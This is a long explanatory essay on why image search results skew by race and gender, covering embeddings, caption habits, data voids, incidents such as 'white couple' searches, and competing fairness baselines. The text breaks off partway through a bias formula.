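# Correcting demographic skew in image search: ambiguous queries, competing standards of fairness, disclosure and who decides

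## How an image search engine connects words with pictures

An image search engine takes a few words and returns pictures. Google Images, the best-known example, opened in July 2001. *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation* (Kellett, 2026) traces it to 2000, when people wanted to see a green dress that Jennifer Lopez had worn and Google could offer only text links. Many searches return pictures of people, and the mix of gender, race and age in those pictures may not match what the searcher asked for. The mix may also differ from the one in the world, or from an even split, and people disagree about whether that is a problem. Engineers can change the mix by altering the training data, the model that matches words with images, or the order of the results. This section follows one query, "couple", from the web to the results page to show where each change acts.

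### From the web to the index

Before anyone types a query, a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and downloads the text, images and videos it finds. Google's guide to how Search works describes three stages (crawling, indexing and serving results) and says that "not all pages make it through each stage". Crawlers do not download pages that require a login or pages whose owners have blocked crawling. Google also leaves some of what it crawls out of the index, the database from which it answers queries. A photo on a wedding photographer's public site can therefore appear under "couple", but a photo in a private family album cannot. The images an engine can rank for a query are its candidate pool.

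During indexing, the engine has to determine what each picture shows. Google tells website owners that it uses captions, titles, nearby text, alt text (a written description for people who cannot see the picture) and computer vision software. It says the filename gives only "very light clues". A picture captioned "happy couple on the beach" is therefore easy to match to the query. If the same picture had no caption, was named IMG00023.JPG and appeared on a page about a hotel's opening hours, the engine would depend much more on the software that inspects the pixels.

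### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Matching words alone would miss a page that says "newlyweds". Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a text or an image, avoid this problem because a well-trained model gives related texts and images similar lists. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) presents a Google model that places text, images, video and audio in the same embedding space, with 3,072 numbers per item by default. Two numbers per item are enough to show the principle.

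The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| × |v|)

Here q is the embedding of the query and v is the embedding of an image. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives q · v. |q| is the length of q drawn as an arrow, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The formula gives a value from −1 to 1, reaching 1 when the two arrows point the same way. In an invented example, "couple" has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5, and the pool holds three pictures whose embeddings also have length 5.

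| Picture | Embedding | q · v | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bride and groom | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Two women cooking together | (0, 5) | 0 + 20 = 20 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Bicycle | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0/25 = 0 |

Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, describe the standard procedure, which scores every image in the pool against the query and returns the K images with the highest scores. If K is 1, the searcher sees the bride and groom. Even if K is 100, the second picture in the table won't appear if the pool holds a hundred other pictures that score above 0.80. The first two pictures in the table are both correct answers to "couple", but a modest gap in their scores can mean that only one kind of couple appears.

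Most of the research on this subject examines CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. At each training step, the model receives a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, which gives N × N numbers. For each image, it converts the N similarities into probabilities, one per text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the text that was actually paired with the image. The same calculation is repeated for each text across all the images. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs,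 so each step compared 32,768 true pairs with more than a billion false ones.

This procedure teaches the model how web pages pair words with images, without giving it a definition of a couple. It treats each text as a false match for every other picture in the batch, including pictures the text would describe well. If pages mostly use the bare word "couple" for a man and a woman, and describe other couples more specifically, the model will place the bare word closer to pictures of a man and a woman than to pictures of other couples.

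One practical reason for using embeddings is speed, because an engine can compute the embeddings of its images in advance. Each new query then requires only one new embedding and many quick comparisons. Dutta and Kanungo (2026), in *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?*, had two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rank images from Flickr30k, a standard set of captioned photographs. The language models did about as well as Gemini Embedding 2, but the precomputed embeddings were better suited to fast search. Newer language models may well rank better than those two, but the difference in speed arises because a language model has to work through the candidates afresh for each query.

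### What people click

Engines also learn from what people do with the results. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* reproduces passages from the September 2025 remedies opinion in the US antitrust case against Google. According to the opinion, Google's Navboost system ranks pages partly by which ones people previously clicked for the same query, and it is trained on 13 months of queries and clicks from all Google users worldwide. Google's data also include how long users hover over a result and how quickly they come back from a page. The passages concern Google's search as a whole and do not show how much weight clicks carry in Google Images.

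Clicks are a poor record of relevance. People can click only on what the engine shows them. They also tend to assume the top result is the best, so it gets more clicks, as *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* (2022) notes. Researchers build such distortions into simulated users. In *Embedding Surgery* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty rankings, one type of simulated user clicks on irrelevant documents with a probability of 0.2.

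Searchers' expectations about people can also affect which pictures rank highly. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, showed participants eight pictures for an occupation and asked them to choose one for a hypothetical business presentation. Participants were more likely to choose a picture whose gender matched the majority in that occupation, even after the researchers controlled for how competent, professional or attractive the person looked. They had no general preference for men or for women. If people click the way these participants chose, an engine that ranks often-clicked pictures higher will move stereotypical pictures up the page, where they will get still more clicks. This effect on ranking is an inference, because the experiment recorded choices in a survey task, not clicks on a working engine.

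### Where a skew can enter

A skew is a difference between the mix of people in the results and a stated baseline, such as the workforce or equal shares. Calling a difference a skew does not imply that it is unfair. A skew can also arise without a prejudiced engineer. Kay and colleagues point out that an engine that accurately indexes biased material will return the same biases.

Skew can enter well before anyone clicks on a result. Couples who hire photographers or pose for stock agencies are not a random sample of couples. Someone then chooses which pictures to put on public pages and what words to put beside them, and people who write captions tend to leave out what they take for granted. These choices shape both the candidate pool and the training data, because both come from the web.

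Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how much of a model's gender skew comes directly from its data. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs that researchers use to train models. The team used software to find nearly 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify, and to label each one's apparent gender and race or ethnicity. They then counted how often men and women appear in images whose text contains particular words. A straight-line fit on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on the collection, which is a lot for such a simple predictor. The rest may come from subtler associations in the data and from the training process. The fit also cannot show that changing the counts would change a model's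 bias by the same amount.

Removing bias from the model would not be enough to balance the results. Kong and colleagues found that ordinary CLIP gave higher scores to pictures of men for the query "engineer". When they applied an earlier method that removes gender information from the embeddings, the link between gender and score almost disappeared. The results still leaned towards men because most of the pictures being searched showed men, and choosing among them without regard to gender keeps that imbalance.

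### What the searcher asked for

Whether a skew counts as a mistake depends first on the query. Kellett recalls that a search for "bow" might bring up both hair bows and bows and arrows when the searcher had only one of them in mind. Someone who searches for "couple" clearly wants two people who are together, but hasn't said who they are. "Couple" and "CEO" are open-ended people queries, which are searches for pictures of people that don't specify who those people are. (Kong and colleagues use "neutral" for queries with no explicit reference to gender or race.) A demographic query contains a demographic term, a word that names a group of people, such as "white", "Black", "woman" or "American". A search for a named person, such as Jennifer Lopez, specifies the individual, so the question of a mix hardly arises.

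A query can be closed in one respect and open in another. "White couple" specifies race but not gender or age, while "American couple" specifies nationality but not race.

Correcting image search results can mean two different things. A relevance correction makes the results fit the query better. For example, if someone searches for "white couple" and gets pictures of Black couples, the results don't match the request. A representation correction changes the mix of people shown when the query leaves that mix open. If someone searches for "couple" and gets a page of young white men with young white women, every picture fits the query, so changing the mix would be a representation correction. The query is the standard for judging a relevance correction, but it is a weak standard at best for a representation correction, because the searcher may have had a purpose they didn't type, such as illustrating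 a leaflet for a particular town.

### Bias and representational harm

Calling a skew a bias requires a further judgement. Much of this literature uses the definition from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). As Kay and colleagues summarise it, a biased system "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. One odd page of results does not meet this definition, and neither does a steady skew that wrongs nobody. Counting the people in search results can establish that a skew is systematic, but not that it is unfair.

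Friedman and Nissenbaum also distinguished three sources of bias, each of which can affect the results for the query "couple". Pre-existing bias comes from individuals or society, and includes the habits of caption writers. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, such as a results page with so few places that a small difference in score can keep some kinds of couple off it entirely. Emergent bias arises in use, when a system does not suit the abilities or values of the people using it, as might happen if an engine tuned on one country's clicks were used in another. Click feedback also develops in use, but it fits this category only loosely, because much of it reflects stereotypes that people already held.

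The unfairness in image search is mostly representational harm, which comes from how a group is depicted or left out rather than from denying its members a job, a loan or another good. Any harm from a page of male engineers, for example, comes from how it affects what people think of engineers and of women. Counting the men and women shown measures only part of this harm. Kay and colleagues found that the pictures of women in results for "construction worker" tended to be sexualised caricatures, so a page with equal numbers of men and women could still demean the women on it.

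### Found and made pictures on one page

In July 2026 Google announced two changes that this account of search does not fully cover. Kellett, a senior engineering director there, described a new home page for Google Images with a gallery of pictures from across the web, updated in real time and tailored to each user's interests. Google planned to offer it first in English to signed-in desktop users in the United States. People can browse such a gallery before typing anything, so there is no query against which to judge the mix of people in it. Two visitors may also see different mixes.

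The other change brings image generation into AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with Google's search results. A user types a description and Nano Banana, Google's image model, makes a new picture. Google planned to offer this to English-language users wherever its AI Mode could already create images. One results page can therefore contain both existing and generated pictures. The search engine selects existing pictures from a pool of candidates, each of which comes from a web page and usually has a caption. Generated pictures don't come from such a pool, so if the user asks only for "a couple", the model has to fill in the pair's race, age and gender as it makes the picture.

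## Why searches such as "white couple" return unexpected people

In January 2019 someone pointed out to Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, that Google Images showed interracial couples to people who searched for "white couples". A search for "black couples" showed only Black couples. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Some Image Search Results Look Racist* (2019) quotes Sullivan's reply that "when people post images of white couples, they tend to say only 'couples'", but that they mention "white" when a couple is mixed. Google's image search relies heavily on words, so it can fail when people leave out the words being searched for.

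The complaint came back in August 2020, when Twitter users found that "white American doctor" brought up Black doctors. Some tried other occupations, and some claimed that somebody had hacked the algorithm, according to TucMag. Sullivan pointed to his earlier explanation. Google gave much the same answer to more complaints in September 2025. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the company cited "difficult and long-standing technical challenges", wrote that search engines "reflect how things on the web are labeled", and invited people to compare the results on other engines.

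In 2017, people who searched for "black baby portraits" on Google got greyscale photographs of mostly white babies. The Next Web's *Googling 'black baby portraits' reveals yet another problem with AI* (2017) rated Bing's results even worse.

Christian Today's *Four years later Google's search bias is as blatant as ever* finds Google's account unconvincing "given the sophistication of these search engines", and adds that searches for "straight couples" fail in the same way. But Sullivan's explanation is a claim about how people write captions, which can be checked without access to Google's systems.

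### How missing words produce the wrong couples

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search engine holds 1,000 photographs of couples. In 900 of them both people are white, and in the other 100 a white person has a partner of another race. The word "white" appears in 1% of the captions in the first group and 30% of those in the second.

| Photographs | Number | Caption contains "white" | Caption does not |
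|---|---|---|---|
| Two white people | 900 | 9 | 891 |
| Mixed couple | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39 | 961 |

An engine that relied on captions alone would find 39 photographs for "white couple", and 30 of them would show mixed couples. Written as a probability:

P(mixed | "white") = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.030 / 0.039 ≈ 0.77

Mixed couples make up 10% of the collection but 77% of the results. The engine also misses 891 of the 900 photographs the searcher wanted.

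Photographs of white couples are nine times as common as photographs of mixed couples, but their captions are thirty times less likely to contain "white". Mixed couples outnumber white couples in the results whenever the second ratio is larger than the first. If 5% of the captions on white couples contained "white", the engine would find 45 white couples and 30 mixed ones, and the share of mixed couples would fall to 40%.

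The same arithmetic can explain why "black couples" worked. Suppose the collection also has 200 photographs of two Black people, and 60% of their captions contain "black", which gives 120 matches. Suppose also that every mixed couple has one Black partner and 30% of those captions contain "black", which gives 30 more. Then 120 of the 150 matches, or 80%, show two Black people.

The habit also affects searches that don't mention race. If an engine ranks captions higher when they contain "couple" and no word for race, it draws on the 961 photographs in the last column of the table. White couples make up 93% of those, compared with 90% of the whole collection. In a real case of this kind, Johanna Burai, who later created the World White Web project, searched for "hand" and found no Black hands until she typed "Black hand", according to the Mozilla Foundation.

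### Do captions really leave white people unmarked?

Linguists call a word "marked" when it carries an extra sign that its counterpart lacks, so "lioness" is marked and "lion" is unmarked. Some extend the idea to people, treating homosexuality, for example, as marked and heterosexuality as unmarked. Captions usually don't name an unmarked group because writers treat it as the default. If Sullivan is right, searches for "straight couples" should fail for the same reason as searches for "white couples", and the example Christian Today used against this explanation actually supports it.

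Research on captions supports it more directly. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) searched the captions of COCO, a widely used collection of photographs that people described for researchers. Annotators mentioned race 18 times as often for people who appeared Black (0.54%) as for people who appeared white (0.03%). When they did describe someone as white, the same caption also mentioned a person of another race 26.9% of the time. This is the pattern Sullivan described, but it is weaker than the invented table assumes, because most captions that described someone as white did not mention a person of another race.

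van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, went through every picture with the word "baby" in its descriptions. There were 504 white babies, and annotators had marked the race of only five. They had marked three of 66 Asian babies and four of 36 Black babies. The counts are small, though they point the same way as COCO's. In both collections the captions came from people working to a researcher's instructions, and a wedding photographer or a stock agency may write differently.

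The habit carries over into models trained on web captions. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested whether CLIP matched photographs of faces to "a photo of a person" or to labels that named a race or ethnicity. CLIP matched 47.9% of white faces to the plain label, compared with 5% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino faces. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared "a person" with "a white person" on three sets of faces, and CLIP matched 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces to the plain phrase.

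These experiments rank texts for a given picture, whereas a search ranks pictures for a given text. A picture of a white face can be closer to "person" than to "white person" and still be closer to "white person" than any picture of a Black face is. So the results show that models learn the captioning habit, but they do not prove that a search based on embeddings would fail on "white couple".

The critics' point about Google's sophistication has some force, because Google does analyze the images themselves. In *What Google sees in an image*, the search consultancy Resoneo tested tens of thousands of AI-generated pictures in November 2026 and described how Google's vision models attach labels such as "footwear" and "snow" to each one, with a confidence score. This is consistent with Google's 2025 statement, which said only that search engines rely "primarily" on the surrounding text. Google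 could probably use such models to improve its results for "white couple", but its software would then have to sort strangers by race. The fact that it hasn't done so isn't evidence that someone skewed the results on purpose. Deliberate bias against white people should affect synonyms as well, but Search Engine Journal's *Why Google Shows Black Doctors in a Search for White Ones* (2020) found that "Caucasian doctors" returned roughly what one would expect. It also found that Bing made the same kind of mistake.

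### Double meanings, unclear scope and missing pages

The idea of an unmarked group explains the results for "white couples" but not those for "black baby portraits", which went wrong because "black" can describe a person or a style of photography. The word "portraits" seems to have led the engine to favour the photographic sense, since "black baby photos" did not fail. Better captions would not have helped much, because the greyscale pictures may well have had accurate ones. The engine needed to use the word "baby" to determine which sense of "black" the searcher meant.

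Captions also leave it unclear which person or thing a word describes. When van Miltenburg searched for white babies, two of the matches described a "white baby stroller". The same problem affects "white couple". In a caption such as "white woman and her Black husband on their wedding day", "white" describes only one partner, but a program that only checks whether the words are present will count it as a match. Models that learn from whole captions face a similar difficulty because, as Girrbach and colleagues note, alt text describes the entire image and not the individuals in it. To match the query correctly, a search engine has to link "white" to a person and check that it applies to both partners.

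Some search phrases appear on hardly any legitimate pages. In September 2020, people who searched for "Jewish baby strollers" saw rows of portable ovens, an antisemitic allusion to the Holocaust. Google said the query was for a product that doesn't exist, according to a statement quoted in JTA's *A Google search for 'Jewish baby strollers' yields anti-Semitic images*. Researchers at the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how hate speech spreads, found 4chan posts from 2017 that deliberately paired the phrase with the pictures. Nobody else had much reason to use the phrase, so the hateful pages were the closest match.

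Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd call this a data void, a search term for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Search Engine Land's *Antisemitic memes in image results highlight vulnerabilities in search* summarises their report and notes that Bing and DuckDuckGo showed the memes too. One type of void in their report involves outdated terms. When reputable writers drop a racial term, for example, searches for it mostly find pages by people who still use it. Another type involves near-synonyms that lead to entirely different pages, as "white doctor" and "Caucasian doctor" did.

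A void is hard to fix by ranking, because there are no good results to move up. Press coverage can make it worse, since articles with screenshots put the same pictures on more pages. Search Engine Roundtable reported that people soon repeated the trick with "Jewish bunk beds". Google at first said it had no policy for removing such content. By 1 October it had acted to remove the meme from its image results, according to Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Google acts to remove disgusting "Jewish baby stroller" meme from image search* (2020). An engine could also ignore "Jewish" and show ordinary strollers, or show nothing.

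Failures often combine several of these causes. Search Engine Journal traced one of the pictures of Black doctors to a stock-photo page with the main heading "White American Doctor". Almost nobody searched for that phrase, so publishers had little reason to use it, and pictures of white doctors presumably appeared under just "doctor". With so few competing pages, one odd heading could move a picture to the top of the results. The word "American" may have contributed, because a program that matches words will also find it in "African American".

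### A clear phrase with loaded pictures

In June 2016 Kabir Alli, an 18-year-old in Virginia, posted a video of two searches. "Three white teenagers" returned stock photographs of smiling people, and "three black teenagers" returned mostly police mugshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 53* collects 18 related reports, including stories from the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post.

None of the four causes applies here. The words had one obvious meaning, they described all three people, and captions do tend to name Black people's race. There was no void either, because the same search on the stock-photo site Shutterstock brought up cheerful pictures of Black teenagers, according to one of the reports. Every mugshot of three Black teenagers matched the query. The results were objectionable because of the setting in which they placed Black teenagers and the contrast with the pictures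 of white teenagers.

Web captions make unexpected results likely. Girrbach and colleagues examined the pictures in the LAION-400M collection whose captions contain any of 63 words related to crime. Black people appeared in them 51% more often than in the collection as a whole and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, while white people appeared 22% less often. Even a search engine that matched words to pictures perfectly would reproduce this pattern. Whether it is acceptable for search to mirror society is a separate question.

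The results changed without any announced correction. A Washington Post story reprinted by NDTV said that both searches soon returned montages from news articles about the controversy. The attention had changed the pictures available to the search engine. Similar queries did not improve, and a search for "three Asian teenagers" still brought up dozens of links to pornography.

### When "American" means white

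Some words skew results without naming a race. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, also by Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), tested whether models that connect pictures and text treat "American" as if it meant "white". They tested CLIP and two similar models, SLIP and BLIP, on 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, which show people facing the camera against a white background. The people pictured were all recruited in the United States and stated their own race or ethnicity.

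BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures, answered yes to "Is this person an American?" for 97% of white people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. When asked which state the person lived in, it named an American state for every white person and answered "China" for 53% of the Asian people. Its captions never mentioned a white person's race but mentioned an Asian person's up to 37% of the time. An image generator guided by CLIP lightened people's skin when the prompt was "an American person". It did so even for white people, so some of that change may have nothing to do with race.

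Other results were less uniform. Wolfe and Caliskan compared how closely each model associated different faces with words such as "we" and "us" as opposed to "they" and "them". All three models associated "we" and similar words more closely with white faces than with Asian ones. CLIP showed no difference between white and Black faces, and SLIP associated these words more closely with Latino faces than with white ones.

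One experiment came close to an image search. For each state, the models ranked 432 photographs, 108 from each group, by how well they matched "a photo of someone who lives in" that state. The researchers then counted how many people from each group were in the top 108. CLIP's results tracked the census fairly well, with state populations accounting for 74% of the variation, but Asian and Black people appeared more often than their share of the population and white people less often. Wolfe and Caliskan took this as a sign that the link between "American" and white does not simply reflect population. The design weakens that inference because a quarter of the photographs showed Asian people, so even a random choice would have put their share far above the census figure in almost every state. Still, a model that links "American" to whiteness does not necessarily return white faces when someone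 searches for people in Ohio.

Later studies found related patterns, which varied between models. In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025), BLIP-2 matched white faces to the United States 67% of the time and Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo 80% of the time, while OpenCLIP favoured Ethiopia and Brazil for Black faces. The researchers chose the countries by where each group mainly lives, so the test measures which country a model associates with a face more than whom it treats as American. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) lists words that InstructBLIP used much more for pictures of Black people than of white people, including "African American". A review in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) connects the 2022 study with a finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled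 light-skinned Western men. Together, these studies make it likely that "American" often carries an unstated racial meaning in such models. None of them tested a commercial image search engine.

### Matching the words and choosing the mix

Fixing the results for "white couple" or "black baby portraits" means making them relevant to the query, which requires no view about how often white or Black people ought to appear. People who disagree about quotas, stereotypes and the duties of search companies can still agree that a picture of a Black man and a white woman does not match "white couple".

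The query "couple" is different because it doesn't specify race. Suppose that 18 of the 20 pictures on the first page show two white people. Reducing that number to 12 would not remove any errors. Anyone who prefers one number to the other, even someone who prefers 18 because the ranking produced it, needs a reason that neither the query nor the pictures supply, such as the make-up of a population or the effect on people who see the page.

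One difficulty with treating "white couple" as a plain matter of accuracy is deciding who is white. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the apparent race of the same pictures, and their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They often disagreed over who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern. The team's software agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but in the full collection it left more than half of the people it detected without a race label. A correction that relies on such software will reject some people who consider themselves white. This is a serious objection to careless correction, but it concerns the meaning of "white" and the limits of photographs, not how many white people should appear.

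Fairness becomes an issue when a company decides which errors to fix. If it fixed results for "black baby portraits" within a week but left "white couples" broken for years, or the reverse, it would be treating searchers unequally, even though each fix would be a matter of relevance. The remedy is to hold all demographic queries to the same standard of accuracy, though that doesn't settle who should appear for "couple".

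### A harder case, "American family"

The word "American" doesn't specify race. If every family on the results page is white, each picture may be correct, but the results as a whole may still reflect a misreading of the word. An engine that treats "American" as "white American" gives Asian American families lower scores because they aren't white. The 2017 engine made a similar mistake with "black".

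A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two kinds of correction. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 pictures of American families, 700 of them white, and a page has room for 20. If race didn't affect the scores, the page would show 14 white families and six others on average. An engine that has learned to associate "American" with whiteness might show 20 white families and no others. Raising the number of other families from none to six corrects a misreading of the query, and the argument for it is that an Asian American family is an American family. Raising it from six to eight or ten, to match the population or produce an equal split, is a representation correction.

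In practice the line is harder to find. Nationality is rarely visible, and BLIP could not identify Americans from their faces. An engine therefore depends on text, which may describe one family as "American" and another as "Korean American", or mention no country at all. The mix of images in the pool also depends on its sources. The Next Web (2017) looked at the first 100 results for "happy family" on Getty Images, which supplies newspapers and advertisers, and counted 87 that featured white families. On Alamy, a rival agency, it counted 95. Six out of 20 is the proportion in the engine's pool, and nobody has shown that it is the right one.

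The same reasoning applies, to a smaller extent, to "couple". Ranking a picture lower only because its caption says "Black couple" is a small relevance error, since the picture matches the word "couple" just as well. Correcting the error might change the page noticeably, but there would still be thousands of equally relevant pictures for the page's 20 places.

### Can an engine know what the searcher wants?

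All of this assumes that results are relevant when they match the words of the query. One could object that searchers want results that suit their purpose, and that the words are only a clue to it. Van Miltenburg, who criticises stereotyped captions, also points out that stereotypes can help a system interpret captions, for example by suggesting that "baseball player" probably refers to a man. By the same logic, if most people who type "American family" have a white family in mind, then a page of white families is the most relevant one, and adding other families makes it less relevant.

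That argument depends on knowing what people have in mind, and the evidence about that is poor. Clicks reflect what the engine has already shown. Some people also search only to see what comes up. After Alli's video spread, many people who typed "three black teenagers" must have wanted to see whether the results were as bad as reported, so a system that learned from their clicks would have been misled by interest in the news story. Google tailors pictures to each user's interests, but those interests don't settle what a user wants from a particular search. A history of wedding searches might suggest that "couple" means a bride and groom, but it won't reveal whether the searcher is making a leaflet for a mostly Black congregation. Guessing a preferred race from someone's history would also mean showing users different racial mixes without their having asked.

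A word that someone has typed is much better evidence of what they want. A person who adds "white" to "couple" has deliberately narrowed the search, and a picture of a mixed couple would rarely suit their purpose as well. Sullivan's apology over the strollers also presumed that people want every word they type to count. In the thread quoted in Audacy's *Users blast Google for anti-Semitic memes in search results, prompting apology*, he explained that Google tries to match all the key terms "as people normally want". That presumption can be wrong, as it was there, but a search engine can usually act on it without knowing anything else about the person.

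A word left out of a query is much weaker evidence of what someone wants than a word included. Some people who type "couple" would be happy with any couple, some picture a white one without noticing, and some have a particular couple in mind and expect to scroll. An engine can avoid assuming which couple is wanted and leave the last two groups to add a word, but only if adding it brings up what they want. When Burai typed "Black hand", most of the results were drawings and pictograms.

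## Skewed compared with what: the workforce, the population, equal shares or the web

In the summer of 2018, women made up 10% of the people in Google's image results for "chief executive". Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* compares this with US employment data, in which 28% of chief executives were women. A footnote adds that women ran 4.8% of Fortune 500 companies. Women's share of the image results was therefore about a third of their share of all chief executives, about twice their share of Fortune 500 chief executives, and a fifth of what an even split would give.

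All of these comparisons are correct, but they use different baselines, and a query like "CEO" doesn't specify which one to use. Researchers mostly choose among four baselines, and each supports a different complaint.

### Four baselines for "CEO"

Someone who compares image results with the workforce can claim that the results misinform people about who does a job. This baseline is convenient because governments publish the figures, but someone still has to choose which workers to count. A person who types "CEO" may be illustrating an article on the Fortune 500 or a guide to starting a company. The baseline also needs data for the right country. Pew Research Center ran job searches for 18 countries and could not say whether most of them showed too many or too few women, because it lacked matching employment figures. The comparison also requires search results that show workers. Of the 239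 job titles Pew started with, only 106 returned mostly pictures of people doing the job. A search for "physical therapist", for example, returned mostly patients.

Comparing the pictures with the population supports the claim that part of the public is missing from view, whatever the reason. This comparison suits queries such as "person" or "couple", which have no corresponding workforce. For "CEO", it combines two gaps. The 10% share in the pictures is 40 percentage points below an even split. The difference between the population and the workforce accounts for 22 of those points, and the difference between the workforce and the pictures accounts for the other 18. A search company might reasonably accept responsibility for the 18 points and attribute the 22 to others.

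By the equal-shares standard, a page is skewed if it gives some groups less visibility than others. This standard works in every country and needs no statistics, only a list of groups. It doesn't describe a real population, so census data can't refute it. For gender, equal shares and population shares nearly coincide, and people can switch between the two standards without noticing. For race, they differ widely. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) compares its sample with census figures in which 58.9% of Americans are white and 1.3% are Native American. An equal split among the six groups in those figures would give each about 17%, nearly thirteen times the Native American share of the population. Merging two of the groups would change every group's share.

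The last baseline is the pool of indexed images that match the query. If women appear in 11% of the pool and 11% of the results, the ranking has added no skew. This comparison helps locate the cause of a skew, but it is much less useful as a standard of fairness because the pool may itself be skewed. Outsiders can't make the comparison for Google, since they see the results but not the index. Kay and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the skews they found came from web pages or from Google's ranking.

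### Nurses, and victims of the Holocaust

People who agree that image results for "CEO" should show more women may disagree about "nurse". In 2018, British searches for nurses showed women 80% of the time, according to Pew Research Center. Suppose women hold 90% of nursing jobs in a country whose results also show 80% women. Matching the workforce would mean halving the share of men in the results, while equal shares would mean showing far more men. For "CEO", both baselines would mean showing more women, so anyone who complains that women are missing from those results has to say which baseline they have in mind.

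Neither today's workforce nor today's population is a relevant standard for historical queries. Some of these queries concern a fixed group of people. The signers of the American Declaration of Independence were all white men, and a results page showing any other mix would be wrong. Others concern millions of people, only some of whom were photographed.

For *Invisible in Search?* (2025), Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova translated the queries "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" into local languages and collected the top 50 Google results from 35 locations, 4,381 results in total. Software estimated that about 40% of the people shown were women and 14.4% were minors. The researchers had expected more women and more children than men, because memorial institutions and press photographs of liberated camps have long emphasised them. They concluded that men dominate Google's picture of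 victimhood.

That conclusion comes from comparing the results with an even split and with the habits of museums. The audit did not compare them with the historical record of who the victims were, which would be necessary to claim that Google misrepresents the victims. Nor did the researchers check that the people in the pictures were victims. Some may have been perpetrators, or politicians at a commemoration, and both would tend to raise the share of men. The indexed images would be a particularly bad standard here because perpetrators took many of the surviving photographs, so a ranking that mirrored those images would partly reproduce what the perpetrators chose to record.

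The setting in which people appear may matter more in these results than the mix of people. About three quarters of the pictures showed people in the setting of the atrocity, such as a camp or a deportation. The share was close to 100% for Italian searches made from Italy and below half for Hebrew and Serbian searches. No gender baseline would settle which of these results pages is fairer to the dead.

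### What "representative" can mean

Much of the disagreement is over what "representative" means. Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the word's history in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* and find that people use it to mean several incompatible things.

"Representative" can mean typical. The typical chief executive is a man, so a search engine that chose each image for typicality would show only men. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Robert and Helen Lynd wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". But they deliberately picked one with few Black and foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and left Black residents out of their results. Readers still took the book as a portrait of America. A search engine that returns only white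 families for "American family" makes much the same mistake.

"Representative" can also mean that a sample has the same proportions as the whole. People usually mean this when they compare results with a workforce or a population, but a sample can only match on a few characteristics. Two genders, six racial groups and four age bands make 48 combinations, and a page with 20 pictures can't include them all, let alone in proportion, so somebody has to decide which characteristics count. Chasalow and Levy quote a Jorge Luis Borges story about a congress meant to represent everyone on earth, whose members wonder whether one delegate represents cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards.

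Coverage is a weaker standard, which requires only that every relevant group appear. Showing groups in proportion to their share of the population does not guarantee coverage. A group that makes up 1.3% of the population would get about a quarter of a picture on a page of 20, so a strictly proportionate page would usually leave it out.

Some researchers call a collection representative when it contains equal numbers from each group. Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji use "user-representative" for test sets of this kind. Equal numbers have a practical purpose there, because software trained on few examples of a group may work badly for its members. That reason doesn't apply to a page of search results, which nobody uses to train or test anything, so an equal split on the page needs a separate justification.

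Chasalow and Levy distinguish between asking whether data are accurate and asking whether they show the future that people want. They draw this distinction from a dispute in the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two thirds of the standard benefit and pointed to mortality figures from the 1870 census. Opponents replied that the end of slavery could change those figures, and that Black customers had a right to equal treatment even if it didn't. Similarly, someone who objects that only 28% of chief executives are women accepts the statistic, so a page of search results that reproduces it won't satisfy them.

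### Two measures and the standards built into them

Research papers often report bias as a single number, which can make the choice of baseline hard to see. Kong and colleagues use a measure called AbsBias@K, where K is the number of results examined. For one query it is

AbsBias = |W − M| / (W + M)

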